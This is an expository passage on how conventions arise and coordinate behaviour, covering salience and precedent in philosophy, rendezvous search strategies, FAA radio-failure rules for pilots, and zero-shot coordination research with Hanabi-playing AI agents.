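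This is a claim about human psychology, and people do seem to share some habits of this kind. For example, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students mostly treated earlier rounds as a precedent for repeating their group's favourite name rather than for choosing the odd one out.

### The grue problem

Sugden explains in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that Lewis's difficulty is closely related to a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised about scientific reasoning. Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. We expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that people find to be green up to a certain time, or find to be blue after it. If that time is now, every emerald examined so far has also been grue, and by the same reasoning we should expect the next one to be blue. Goodman wanted a principle for deciding which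 past patterns we may project into the future. He called such patterns "projectible".

An Oberlin resident could describe the past in a similar way. Every call restored so far fits both the rule "the caller calls back" and the rule "the caller calls back until today, and the other person calls back from now on". Sugden reads Lewis as answering that people may project a pattern to the extent that it uses analogies they find natural.

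Sugden illustrates this with two towns. A resident of the first remembers ten recent cut-off calls, and each time the other person acted on the rule "the caller calls back". In the second town, the other person's behaviour also fitted a rule all ten times, but the rule was that the caller calls back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, and the person who received the call calls back on other days. The two patterns are equally real, but the resident of the second town is much less likely to notice the pattern or expect it to continue.

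Arithmetic suggests that this is more than a failure of imagination. If people called or waited at random, the chance that ten cases would all fit "the caller calls back" is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that they would all fit either this rule or its opposite is 1 in 512. But 128 possible rules assign each day of the week to one person or the other. If the ten calls included every day of the week, the first call on each day could go either way, and only the other three would have to match an earlier call on the same day. The chance that some weekday rule would fit by luck is therefore 1 in 8. A simple pattern is better evidence that people are not choosing at random, because there are so few simple patterns that could fit by luck.

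Sugden defends this way of reasoning in general. He imagines asking the men at a lecture where each comes in the birth order of his mother's sons, and finding that the first ten are all third sons. He estimates that about one man in 14 is a third son, so ten in a row would occur by chance about once in 250 billion tries. A listener with no theory about third sons would still conclude that this was no accident and expect the eleventh man to be one too. Any other exact sequence of ten would also be very unlikely, but no one would see a pattern in most of them.

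This argument does not remove the grue problem, because "the caller calls back until today" is also a single rule that fits every case. But the problem is less serious for coordination than for science, because the right thing to do after a cut-off depends on which words people find natural, while the colour of the next emerald does not. If everyone in Oberlin found it obvious that the rule should reverse today, reversing it would restore their calls. Two agents with a very odd sense of what is natural could still make the same choice if they shared it.

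### How the first precedent catches on

Sugden also uses salience to explain how a convention can arise without agreement. In his model, phone calls between pairs of people from a large population are cut off, and each person must call back or wait without knowing who the other person is. At first, nobody distinguishes the original caller from the person called. If more than half of the population calls back, waiting works better, and if fewer than half do, calling works better. As people learn from experience, the share that calls back settles at one half, and pairs restore only half of their calls.

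Now suppose people notice who made the original call. If 55 per cent of callers happen to call back, the people they called will succeed 55 per cent of the time by waiting and 45 per cent by calling. More of them will learn to wait, which makes calling back more successful for callers. A small accidental difference can grow until every caller calls back. Had the difference gone the other way, the rule would have been that the person called calls back.

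Accidents of this kind may be too brief for anyone to notice if people have to look for every possible pattern. Sugden argues that a convention is much more likely to form when the accident matches a distinction that people already find salient, such as that between the caller and the person called. His weekday town is a good reason to doubt the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who developed a similar model and thought that an evolutionary theory no longer needed salience. The town's residents had a regularity to build on but probably would not have seen it.

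### Whether salience gives anyone a reason

Lewis's account relies on people being drawn to what stands out, or at least expecting others to be. Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that reason alone would not lead perfectly rational people to do either. She imagines that a kidnapper has locked two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each cell has four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple. Both strangers will go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. They then hear a radio report about a party for the president at which the tablecloths, clothes and food will all be red.

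Red now stands out for both of them, and each knows that it stands out for the other. Sally should press red if Joe will. To find out whether he will, she tries to reproduce his reasoning, but he has concluded only that he should press red if she will. Neither can tell from the other's reasoning what the other will do. Gilbert therefore concludes that salience by itself gives them no reason to press red, even if it is common knowledge that both are rational and want to live.

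She supports this with a variation in which the radio reports that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red still stands out, but only as the colour that neither will choose, so it is hard to see how that could be a reason to choose it.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that people have good reason to choose the salient option because doing so is the only way, or the easiest and most reliable way, to coordinate. Gilbert replies that any other colour would work just as well if both chose it. She replies similarly to Gauthier, who had the players choose between seeking what stands out and picking at random. It would be good if both sought what stands out, but Sally has reason to do so only if she expects Joe to, and she is no closer to knowing whether he will.

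The argument seems right for people who know nothing about each other except that they are rational, but even a little extra information can change the result. Suppose Sally thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Joe will feel drawn to red, and that otherwise he will choose at random. He will then press red with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and each of the other colours with probability 0.225, so Sally should press red. Anyone who knew how Schelling's respondents answered would have much stronger grounds than this.

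Gilbert accepts that such knowledge would help. She suggests that people may feel an instinctive pull towards what stands out, and have no reason to resist it when they know that others feel it too. On her view, Lewis did not claim that salience is a reason in itself, although many of the philosophers he influenced did. Her objection is therefore a bigger threat to the idea that reason alone explains coordination than to Lewis's theory.

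Sugden's response takes the same approach as Lewis, who assumed that people tend to repeat what has worked unless they have a strong reason to do otherwise, and asked what would happen if they did. Lewis did not try to prove that following precedent is rational. Sugden treats the result as practical advice, which is good if it serves each person well given how others actually behave, and still does so when everyone follows it. "Project the pattern that seems most natural to you" normally passes both tests, though not because a perfectly rational stranger would have to accept it.

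Postema (2008), in *Salience Reasoning*, argues that people reason together, in the sense that each looks for an option that makes sense as a guide for both. He rejects the common view that they merely notice what stands out to them and predict what will stand out to others. He argues that even a person who chooses what most people would notice, and expects the partner to do the same, is already relying on a rule for the two of them. He acknowledges that his view is close to team reasoning.

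Postema's account fits people who choose Ford or Tianjin, but it doesn't show that Gilbert made a mistake. Sally could reason on behalf of the pair and still wonder whether Joe was doing the same. Postema also presents his account as the better explanation in many situations, not all.

### Conventions with a later self

A person's later self is about as similar a partner as anyone could have. The philosopher Andrei Marmor argued that people cannot have conventions with themselves, because coordination problems arise when agents don't know what others have done, whereas people know what they have done themselves. In *Convention for One*, O'Connor (2026) replies that people often forget what they have done, or would rather not have to remember it.

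In one of O'Connor's examples, Kate has to take a pill well before breakfast. She takes it during the night if she wakes up, but in the morning she can't always remember whether she did. So she starts tipping the bottle over after taking the pill. The earlier Kate knows whether she has taken it and the later Kate needs to know, and they succeed if they give the bottle's position the same meaning, even if it's the opposite of the one Kate chose.

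Other examples involve dividing up work or repeating an action. Tori feeds her three cats once a day, always just before bed, so that she doesn't have to remember whether she fed them in the morning. Ryan can reach his chickens through either of two doors, but in winter he always uses the front one because that keeps the snow on the path trampled down. He would benefit from this habit even if his memory were perfect.

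Lewis raised the possibility of personal conventions in 1975, writing that we might think of such a case as a convention among the "time-slices" of one person. O'Connor thinks he did not mean this literally. She accepts that some of the examples are borderline and that anyone who defines conventions as social will reject them all. Personal conventions also tend to be less stable than social ones, since only one person has to change. Tori, for example, could switch tomorrow to feeding her cats in the morning.

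These habits show that two agents with almost the same mind can still need a rule. Such agents can also face the same ambiguity as Ann and Paul. Suppose Kate's doctor tells her to take two pills at different times of night. After the first pill, she might tip the bottle over, because that has always meant "I took a pill", or leave it upright, because a tipped bottle has always meant "nothing left to take". Later, she has to read the bottle the same way. She probably will, since the same reading is likely to seem natural to her both times, but she may not if she is half asleep one time and wide awake the other.

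### What two agents must share

For a precedent to guide two agents in a new case, each must know of some earlier success, though not necessarily the same one. Both must also find the same similarity between the old case and the new one more natural than other similarities, and have some reason to expect this of each other. This leaves open where their shared sense of similarity comes from. In *A framework for community-based salience*, Hédoin (2014) argues that what is salient depends on community membership, and proposes this as both an alternative and a complement to the usual view that salience is a natural property of things.

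They also need to be able to apply the rule to the new case using what each of them knows. Two strangers on the telephone both know who made the call, but they may not know which of them is older. This is one reason "the caller calls back" works for a whole town, while "the older person calls back" would work only for people who know each other.

Sugden's example of a newcomer to Oberlin shows why agents may need to look past the description that comes to mind first. The newcomer has been cut off on four calls, each with a different person. He made all four calls, and each time he called back and got through. "I call back" comes to mind more easily than "the caller calls back", but he has good reason to prefer the second, because people all over town are unlikely to be following a rule about him. They could be following a rule such as "the newer resident calls back", but that rule would often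 fail, because many of them wouldn't know who had lived there longer. If "I call back" is the only pattern that occurs to him, however, Sugden thinks he should follow it, since it has worked so far.

Suppose two such newcomers know only that pattern, and one phones the other. When the system cuts them off, both call back, because they have drawn the same lesson from the same kind of experience, and both find the line busy.

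## Rules agreed before parting: three meeting places and a failed aircraft radio

The two newcomers would have got through if they had agreed beforehand who should call back. We can calculate the value of such an agreement in rendezvous search, which Alpern's *Ten Open Problems in Rendezvous Search* describes as the problem of how two or more agents lost in the same region can best find each other.

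In the version Alpern proposed in 1976, two people sit in separate rooms with n telephones each, and a wire connects each phone in one room to a phone in the other. At every step, each person picks up a phone and says hello. They want to pick up a connected pair as soon as possible, but they don't know which phones are connected. Two people looking for each other among n places face the same problem if they have no shared names for the places.

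Suppose there are three places and the two people start at different ones. At each step, each person can stay or move to either of the other places. If they swap places, they miss each other.

| What they have agreed | What they do | Mean number of steps | Longest possible search |
|---|---|---|---|
| To meet at a place both know by name | Both go there | 1 | 1 step |
| Who waits and who searches | One stays while the other tries the remaining places | 1.5 | 2 steps |
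| How to choose at random between waiting and searching | Both follow the strategy described below | 2.5 | No limit |
| Nothing | Each goes to a random place at every step | 3 | No limit |

With agreed roles, the searcher is equally likely to find the other person on the first or second step, so the mean is 1.5 steps. With random moves, they have a one in three chance of meeting at each step, so the mean is 3 steps.

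### Where the 2.5 comes from

In 1990, Anderson and Weber proposed the strategy in the third row, which divides the search into blocks of two steps. At the start of each block, each person independently makes a random choice. With probability 1/3, they spend both steps at the place where they began the search. Otherwise, they visit the other two places in random order.

Suppose Ann starts at A and Ben at B, leaving C empty. If both search, each goes first either to C or to the other's starting place. If both go to C first, they meet there at step 1. If both go to C second, they swap places at step 1 and meet at C at step 2. Otherwise, they miss each other. The table shows how the probabilities add up over one block.

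| Choices | Meet at step 1 | Meet at step 2 | Don't meet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| One stays, one searches | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Both search | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| All cases | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If they don't meet, they have used two steps and face the same problem again. The mean number of steps, m, therefore satisfies

m = 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (2 + m),

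which gives m = 2.5.

If each person stays with probability s, the chance of meeting at each step of a block is q = s(1 − s) + (1 − s)²/4, and the mean time to meet is 1/q − 1/2 steps. This mean is lowest when s is 1/3. It rises to 2.7 if each tosses a coin to decide whether to stay, and to 3.5 if both always search, while two people who always stay never meet.

This shows that 1/3 is the best probability for a strategy of this form, but a different kind of strategy might have been faster. Anderson and Weber's argument that none was faster had a flaw. Weber (2009), in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3*, proved that no strategy beats 2.5 if both people have to use the same one. He cut the search off after a fixed number of steps and listed the meeting time for every pair of routes. He then rounded some of these times down to get an easier problem that he could solve.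 Rounding down can only make the search look faster, so the answer is a lower limit for the real problem, and the 1990 strategy reaches it.

The strategy isn't the best for every purpose. Two people who use it have a 1 in 9 chance of not having met after four steps, and Weber notes that another strategy reduces this to 1 in 10.

### Why identical searchers need a random draw

Two people who have agreed on roles follow different instructions, which identical deterministic agents in identical situations can't do. Suppose two robots run the same program, start at two of three places arranged in a circle, and agree on which way is clockwise. Neither has found the other, so they have the same information and either both stay or both move in the same direction. In each case they remain one place apart and again have the same information, so they never meet.

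If the robots define clockwise differently, they may meet by luck. But Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026) point out in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* that under any deterministic strategy, the robots have a substantial chance of chasing each other forever, so the mean meeting time is infinite.

The robots can take different roles only if they differed in some way before the search or if they draw at random. A parent and child can agree that the child waits, and two telephone callers can rely on which of them made the original call. A random draw works only if the agents draw independently. Two copies of a program that start their random-number generators from the same seed will keep making the same choices. The same problem could affect copies of a language model that need to give different answers.

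Even the strategy that takes 2.5 steps depends on a kind of agreement, because both people have to use it. If Ann knows that Ben is using it, she can do equally well by always waiting or always searching. But if Ben reasons the same way and they both wait, they will never meet. Cembrano and colleagues mention a suggestion that a survival guide could publish a good strategy for people who need to meet in an unfamiliar place. The guide couldn't just tell readers to wait, because both people might be reading it.

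Roles still help when there are more places. With n places and different starting points, if one agent waits while the other searches, they meet after n/2 steps on average, according to *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*. Without roles, the 1990 strategy takes about 0.829n steps on average when n is large, as *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (2020) reports. Nobody knows the best strategy without roles for large n, but mathematicians have shown that it takes at least about 0.639n steps on average.

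With four places, the 1990 strategy takes about 3.42 steps, compared with 2 for a pair that has agreed who waits. Cembrano and colleagues found a faster strategy for four or more places. If the first two of three successive tours began at the same place, the third begins there too. Otherwise, it begins somewhere new. With four places, this strategy is faster than the 1990 one by about 0.00125 of a step, far less than the 1.42 steps saved by agreeing who waits.

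Shared names for places can make it unnecessary to give each person a separate role. *Rendezvous Search on the Labeled Line* considers two people on a line segment who always know their own position. If neither end is favoured and starting points further from the centre are no more likely than those near it, both should go straight to the centre and wait. Leaving messages also helps. Even a note that reads "I was here" keeps the mean search time below a constant times the square root of n.

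### What reasoning can do without an agreement

People don't need a convention for every coordination problem. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) studied games in which the players win or lose together. They asked which of these games the players could be sure of winning if they knew which combinations of choices won but ignored the names of the options and players.

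In one example, three robbers want to steal a cake but have to scatter before agreeing on a plan. They can enter through the front door with a crowbar or through the dark basement with a lantern, and either way they need a ladder to reach the cake. Each robber carries one of these tools. The crowbar is only useful at the front door and the lantern only in the basement, so the robbers carrying them should go to those entrances. The robber with the ladder can then go to either entrance, and the two who meet there will get the cake.

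Other games take several steps of reasoning. In the game below, one player chooses a row and the other a column.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Win | Lose | Lose |
| **B** | Win | Win | Lose |
| **C** | Lose | Win | Win |

The row player should not choose A, because B wins whenever A does and also wins against Y. Similarly, the column player should choose Y over Z. Once each player expects the other to have ruled out the worse option, B is better than C and Y is better than X, so they choose B and Y and win.

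Players can also use symmetry. Suppose two people win if both go through a white door, or if each goes through a different one of three grey doors. The grey doors are interchangeable, so neither person can tell which one to leave for the other. If both choose grey doors at random, they will pick the same one and lose a third of the time. They can be sure of winning only if both choose the white door. The same kind of reasoning favours the 9 over three 10s, and Goranko and colleagues argue that it can count as purely rational. In both games, it works only if the partner reasons the same way.

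Now suppose there are only two grey doors, both leading to the same courtyard, while the white door leads to a separate garden. Two people win if they end up together. They could choose a grey door because it gives them a better chance of meeting a partner who picks at random, or the white door because it is the simplest choice, as the only door to the garden. Either argument works, but only if both people use it. Goranko and colleagues conclude that at least one of these principles can't be purely rational, and perhaps neither is. They find it hard to say exactly where pure reasoning ends and convention begins.

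Some games have no solution of this kind, the simplest being the choice between two equally good meeting places. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) studied two players who keep trying until they win. They found that matching on one of several initially indistinguishable options is the type of game that takes longest on average to win under the best possible strategy.

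Even these games become easy with shared names and an agreement. Goranko and colleagues note that players could win every game by agreeing in advance to always take the winning combination that comes first alphabetically. They wouldn't need to know which game they would face.

### A rule for a silent aircraft

Aviation authorities also use agreed rules for a problem whose details they can't predict. Pilots flying under instrument flight rules may be in cloud and unable to see other aircraft, so controllers keep them apart by giving each flight a clearance. This sets a route, an altitude and a clearance limit, the point to which the pilot has permission to fly. If an aircraft's radio fails, the controller has to keep others away from it without being able to ask what its pilot will do next.

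The US rule is section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *IFR operations*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells pilots in its manual section *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* that controllers will assume pilots are following this rule. The FAA's instructions to controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (2014), describe control of an aircraft that has lost radio contact as "based on anticipated pilot actions" and refer controllers to the pilots' procedures. Pilots and controllers can therefore each look up what the FAA has told the other to expect.

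A pilot who can fly by sight should keep doing so and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot has to work out a route, an altitude and a time to begin the approach. The rule gives an order of precedence for the route.

| Situation when the radio fails | Route to follow | Why both sides know it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot has an assigned route | The route in the last clearance | The controller gave it to the pilot |
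| The controller is steering the aircraft by radar | Straight to the point, route or airway named in the steering instructions | The controller named it |
| No assigned route, but the controller has said what to expect | The expected route | The controller told the pilot |
| Neither an assigned nor an expected route | The route in the flight plan | The pilot filed it before the flight |

The pilot may know of a shorter route or one with better weather, but it would be a poor choice for coordination because the controller might not think of it.

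On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one the controller assigned, the minimum for instrument flight there, and the one the controller said to expect later. Including the minimum keeps the aircraft safe even if the last assigned altitude is too low for the ground ahead.

### One flight through the rule

In an example from the manual's 2015 edition, the FAA describes a pilot cleared to fly through points a, b, c and d to e. The pilot is between a and b at an assigned altitude of 6,000 feet, expecting to climb to 8,000 feet at b, when the radio fails. Under the rule, the pilot keeps to the assigned route. The altitudes, in feet, are as follows.

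| Part of the route | Last assigned | Minimum | Told to expect | Altitude to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 6,000 | 5,000 | Not until b | 6,000 |
| b to c | 6,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| c to d | 6,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| d to e | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The pilot may have to start climbing to 11,000 feet before c if c has a minimum crossing altitude. After d, the pilot descends to 8,000 feet, even though the minimum there is 7,000. A controller with the same figures can calculate every climb and descent.

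Now suppose e is the destination airport. The aircraft took off at 1:00 and the flight plan allowed two hours, so the estimated arrival time is 3:00. A tailwind brings it over the airport at 2:35. In a March 2010 letter, the FAA considered a flight that was 25 minutes early in this way and said that the pilot could not simply land.

An instrument approach does not usually begin at the airport itself. If the controller had given the pilot a time to expect further clearance, the pilot would leave the clearance limit at that time. Without one, the pilot flies over the airport, continues to a point where an approach begins, and circles there until it is time to descend, so that the approach starts as close as possible to 3:00.

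If the clearance limit had been a point where an approach begins, the pilot would have waited there. The pilot would have begun the descent at the time the controller gave for further clearance or, if the controller gave none, at the estimated arrival time.

Controllers also use these times. Under the FAA's *Control Actions*, if an aircraft is overdue or has not reported, controllers must restrict or suspend other instrument flights that it might affect, unless they can separate traffic by radar. They do so for 30 minutes after the relevant time, which may be when they told the pilot to expect further clearance, or the later of their own and the pilot's arrival estimates. They also keep the runway lights on from at least 30 minutes before the estimated arrival.

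These rules are partly arbitrary, as Lewis's definition of a convention requires. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, quotes a different rule for airspace without radar. The pilot keeps to the last assigned speed and level, or the minimum altitude if higher, for 20 minutes after failing to report at a compulsory point, and then follows the flight plan. If our pilot had followed this rule, the aircraft could have passed b at 6,000 feet while an American controller expected it to climb to 8,000. Either rule could work, but only if the pilot and controller both follow it.

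### How the same words can suggest different actions

Like Lewis's telephone precedents, a written rule can be applied to a new case in more than one way. In a note in its 2015 manual, kept in the 2023 edition, the FAA explains that the expected altitude applies only from the time or place the controller specified. Our pilot should therefore not climb to 8,000 feet before that point, although "the highest of the three altitudes" could be read as requiring the climb as soon as the radio fails. If the radio fails after that time or place, the pilot should ignore the expected altitude. This makes sense because the controller could still have ordered the climb when it was due, and didn't.

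Some arrival charts create a similar problem because they show altitudes for pilots to expect. Both the pilot and controller can see these figures, but the FAA says pilots must not use them after a radio failure unless a controller specifically told them to expect those altitudes. In July 2009, the FAA also told a pilot to maintain the highest of the three altitudes even if the chart for the planned arrival required lower ones. So the pilot and controller have to know whether the rule uses a figure, even when it is conspicuous and they both have it.

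The clearance limit has caused particular confusion. The relevant part of the rule was once headed "Leave Holding Fix" (a holding fix is a point where aircraft circle while they wait). The heading later became "Leave Clearance Limit". In November 2010, the FAA explained to a pilot that the holding fix and the clearance limit can be different places, since the limit for a pilot cleared to an airport is the airport. In March 2011, the FAA had to explain to the same pilot that the new heading did not mean he should circle over the airport.

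In 2017, another pilot, Jeff Van West, argued that waiting for the estimated arrival time had become unsafe. Controllers could usually see a silent aircraft on radar and would clear the airspace around it. Its pilot might not have read the FAA's letters, or might declare an emergency and land at once, so controllers had to prepare for an immediate approach anyway. A pilot who waited would use up fuel and block other traffic.

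The FAA rejected the proposal in its *Request for Legal Interpretation of 14 CFR § 91.185(c)(3)(ii)* (2018). It agreed that pilots rarely need this part of the rule, but said controllers rely on the filed arrival time for other safety decisions, and seeing an aircraft on radar does not replace talking to its pilot.

Van West's argument is strongest where radar is available, because a controller who can see the aircraft descend doesn't have to rely entirely on the rule. Landing immediately could also be a good convention if everybody expected it, but one pilot can't safely adopt it just because it would be a better rule. If controllers aren't sure which rule pilots will follow, they have to keep the airspace clear for both, which for our early flight could mean from 2:35 until after 3:00.

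### What the controller cannot know

The pilot's first decision depends on whether the weather is clear enough to fly by sight, which the pilot can see but the controller may have to guess. Even if both know the weather is clear, the instruction to land "as soon as practicable" does not identify an airport. In the 2015 manual, the FAA says the phrase doesn't mean "as soon as possible", and that pilots need not land at an unsuitable airport or just a few minutes short of their destination.

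The instruction to go to "a fix from which an approach begins" is also incomplete if an airport has several, because the regulation does not specify which one. The pilot and controller still face a small focal-point problem, since the controller has to predict which fix the pilot will choose. The wind may help, because aircraft normally land into it.

The FAA acknowledges in its current manual that it can't write a rule for every situation. It expects pilots to use good judgement and allows them to depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires. This flexibility is sensible because an aircraft may not have enough fuel to follow the predictable route, but it makes pilots' actions harder to predict when they use it.

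Pilots and controllers can make up for some of this by communicating in other ways. A pilot who can't talk can set the transponder, a device that replies to radar signals, to code 7600, which shows controllers that the radio has failed if the aircraft is within radar coverage. If the pilot can still hear, FAA instructions let controllers ask questions and have the pilot answer by turning the aircraft or changing the transponder setting.

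A pilot also has to decide how long to wait before treating silence as a radio failure. In a report that NASA's aviation safety programme passed on in *ATC Communication Failure Procedures* (2025), an airline captain complained that official guidance sets no time limit. Some pilots might wait one minute and others five. At 250 knots, an aircraft travels about 4 nautical miles in one minute and 21 in five. Controllers have a five-minute limit, but it is for reporting an aircraft as suspicious, not for when the pilot should start following the radio-failure rule.

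### When the controllers go silent

The rule works best when one aircraft loses contact and controllers can still move all the others. In spring 2025, equipment failures cut controllers off from aircraft around Newark, New Jersey. Chip Wright, an airline pilot who was on his way there during one of the failures, argues in AOPA's *The problem with lost com procedures* that the FAA wrote its guidance with a single aircraft in mind. If the controllers' equipment fails, dozens of pilots may have to apply the rule at once, and several may have the same estimated arrival time.

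Another pilot in the NASA bulletin said that at Newark the procedure could send two or three aircraft to circle at the same point and altitude until their arrival times. NASA had not verified the report, but the danger follows from the rule itself. The rule lets a controller predict what each pilot will do, and relies on the controller to keep the aircraft apart. Without the controller, pilots in similar situations do similar things, like the robots with the same program. This keeps the robots from meeting, but it could bring the aircraft dangerously close together.

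A rule could use differences between the pilots, such as their flight numbers, to assign them different waiting altitudes, as long as there were enough safe altitudes and every pilot knew the system. Wright reported that the FAA was working with airlines, pilots' unions and others on a procedure for large failures. He suggested that, until there was one, pilots who were certain of a widespread failure and were flying on instruments should consider using their emergency authority to get away from traffic and land at a suitable nearby airport. He acknowledged that controllers would not expect this. Other pilots also wouldn't know which airport to avoid.

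## Agents that start alike and learn apart

Pilots and controllers can follow the same radio-failure rule because they read it in the same place. Agents can also develop a rule through practice, but two agents that practise separately may develop different rules, even if they have the same design and task. This is a central difficulty in zero-shot coordination, where an agent must cooperate with a separately trained partner it has never met.

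### How a hint gets a private meaning

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used Hanabi to study the problem. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The players try to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint by pointing out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are scarce, and three wrong plays end the game. Players therefore score more if a hint conveys more than its literal content, such as which card to play next.

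Programs often learn such games by self-play, in which one program controls both players over a very large number of games and gradually adjusts its choices to raise the score. This can create a code. Suppose, in a simplified game, that the partner must play their first or second card, only one of which is right, and the other player can hint "red" or "blue". Early in training, the partner happens to play the first card 55 per cent of the time after a red hint and 45 per cent of the time after a blue one. The player giving hints then does slightly better by hinting red when the first card is right. Once that becomes a habit, the partner does better by always playing the first card after a red hint. The chance difference has become a rule, as it did in Sugden's model of the telephone callers. In another training run, with different random numbers, red could just as easily come to mean the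 second card.

Codes like this appeared in the real game. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean that its partner should discard their first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by each of four methods. The twelve agents trained by each method differed in their random numbers and in some details of their neural networks. The researchers measured how well each agent played with the partner it had trained with and with the other eleven. They call play with the other eleven cross-play.

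| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting one's own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus predicting one's own cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play were nearly perfect with the partners they trained with but almost useless with agents from other runs. The agents in the last two rows also had to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard. This seems to have encouraged them to use the literal meaning of hints, which is the same in every run.

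The differences between the networks probably account for some of the failures. An older self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random numbers. But the researchers had picked that agent for its high cross-play score, so it may not be typical.

### Labels that could be swapped

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to stop agents from relying on arbitrary codes. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. The players have no shared names for the levers, so they can't tell the nine better ones apart.

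A self-play program settles on one of the nine, say lever 3, because pulling it earns 1 point every time the program plays with itself. Other-play tests the same plan with the partner's labels swapped at random, in any way that leaves the game unchanged. If J(a, b) is the average score when the players follow plans a and b, self-play searches for the plans with the highest J(a, b), while other-play searches for those with the highest average of J(a, φ(b)), where φ is one of these random swaps.

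| Plan | Score if labels stay the same | Average score if the partner's labels are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Both pull lever 3, which pays 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Both pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A swap can turn lever 3 into any of the nine equal levers, so players who choose it match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever can't be swapped without changing the payoffs, so agents trained with other-play choose it, just as a team reasoner chooses the 9 over three 10s. The researchers also trained agents by level-k reasoning, and these did badly in Hanabi cross-play. A possible reason is that a level-1 player expects a random partner, and in the lever game such a player would pass over the 0.9 lever, just as it passes over the 9.

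Swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged. During other-play training, each player sees the colours in its own random arrangement, so a code such as "red means the first card" stops working. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained this way and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. They weren't told how either agent worked.

Other-play does not eliminate every private code. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works equally well however the colours are swapped, so the training gives agents no reason to avoid it.

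### When two plans are equally good

Other-play is also incomplete as a theory, because a game can have several best plans that don't work together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, demonstrate this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. In each round, the players win 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 point if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

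Without shared labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they have a precedent, but they can use it in two ways, by both pulling the same lever again or by both switching to the other one. If they miss, they choose at random again. Either plan earns an average of 0.5 points, because random choices average zero and half the time the players match in the first round and are then sure of a point in the second.

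But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose that point instead of winning it, and their average falls to −0.5. In the experiments, training produced the two plans about equally often, so two agents from separate runs would average about 0, no better than if they tossed coins in both rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues solved this by adding a shared tie-break. Each designer trains up to 32 agents, scores their plans with a formula and keeps the highest-scoring plan. The formula can be arbitrary as long as every designer uses the same one. Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with random settings. Agents chosen this way achieved close to the best possible score with partners from other runs.

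The researchers proved that this method is optimal when players share a training method but no labels. They still find it unsatisfactory, because sharing an arbitrary formula is a form of prior agreement, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid. They would prefer a tie-break that people might find natural, such as a preference for simple plans, which could favour repeating the lever. They suggest letting designers share general ideas about training but not random numbers, settings or code, and admit that general ideas are hard to separate from implementation details.

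Ties like this may also explain some of the gap between 23.93 and 15.32 in Hanabi. If so, training the agents for longer would not close it.

### Making separate runs converge

Other-play also requires designers to know in advance which labels can be swapped. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that doesn't require this. It uses a standard training method but gives agents an unusually large bonus for keeping their choices random, which discourages them from committing to an accidental code.

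Their simplest example has three actions. The table shows what both players receive.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together can earn 2 by settling on action 1 or action 2. If half of all pairs settle on each, partners from different pairs earn 0 on average, so they would do better to choose action 3 and be sure of 1. When Forkel and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 1.0 or less, agents settled on action 1 or action 2, but at 1.2 and above they all favoured action 3.

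The researchers proved that in any fully cooperative game of this kind, an idealised version of training with a large enough bonus reaches the same plan from every starting point. An agent can then always take the action it has come to favour most instead of choosing at random. In Hanabi, this method produced the best cross-play scores yet between separate runs.

Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee good play. In another game, Yokai, a bonus large enough to bring every run to the same plan produced extremely poor players. The runs also share a training method and bonus size, so their designers have still agreed on those in advance.

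### Language models and the light bulb

Language models have an advantage over these agents because they learn from human writing before they play. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 models on Hanabi. The best averaged around 15 to 18 points, below good human players. But when different models played together, they scored between what each achieved with copies of itself. Their scores did not collapse as the self-play agents' scores had, perhaps because the models had been trained on similar writing about hints and card games.

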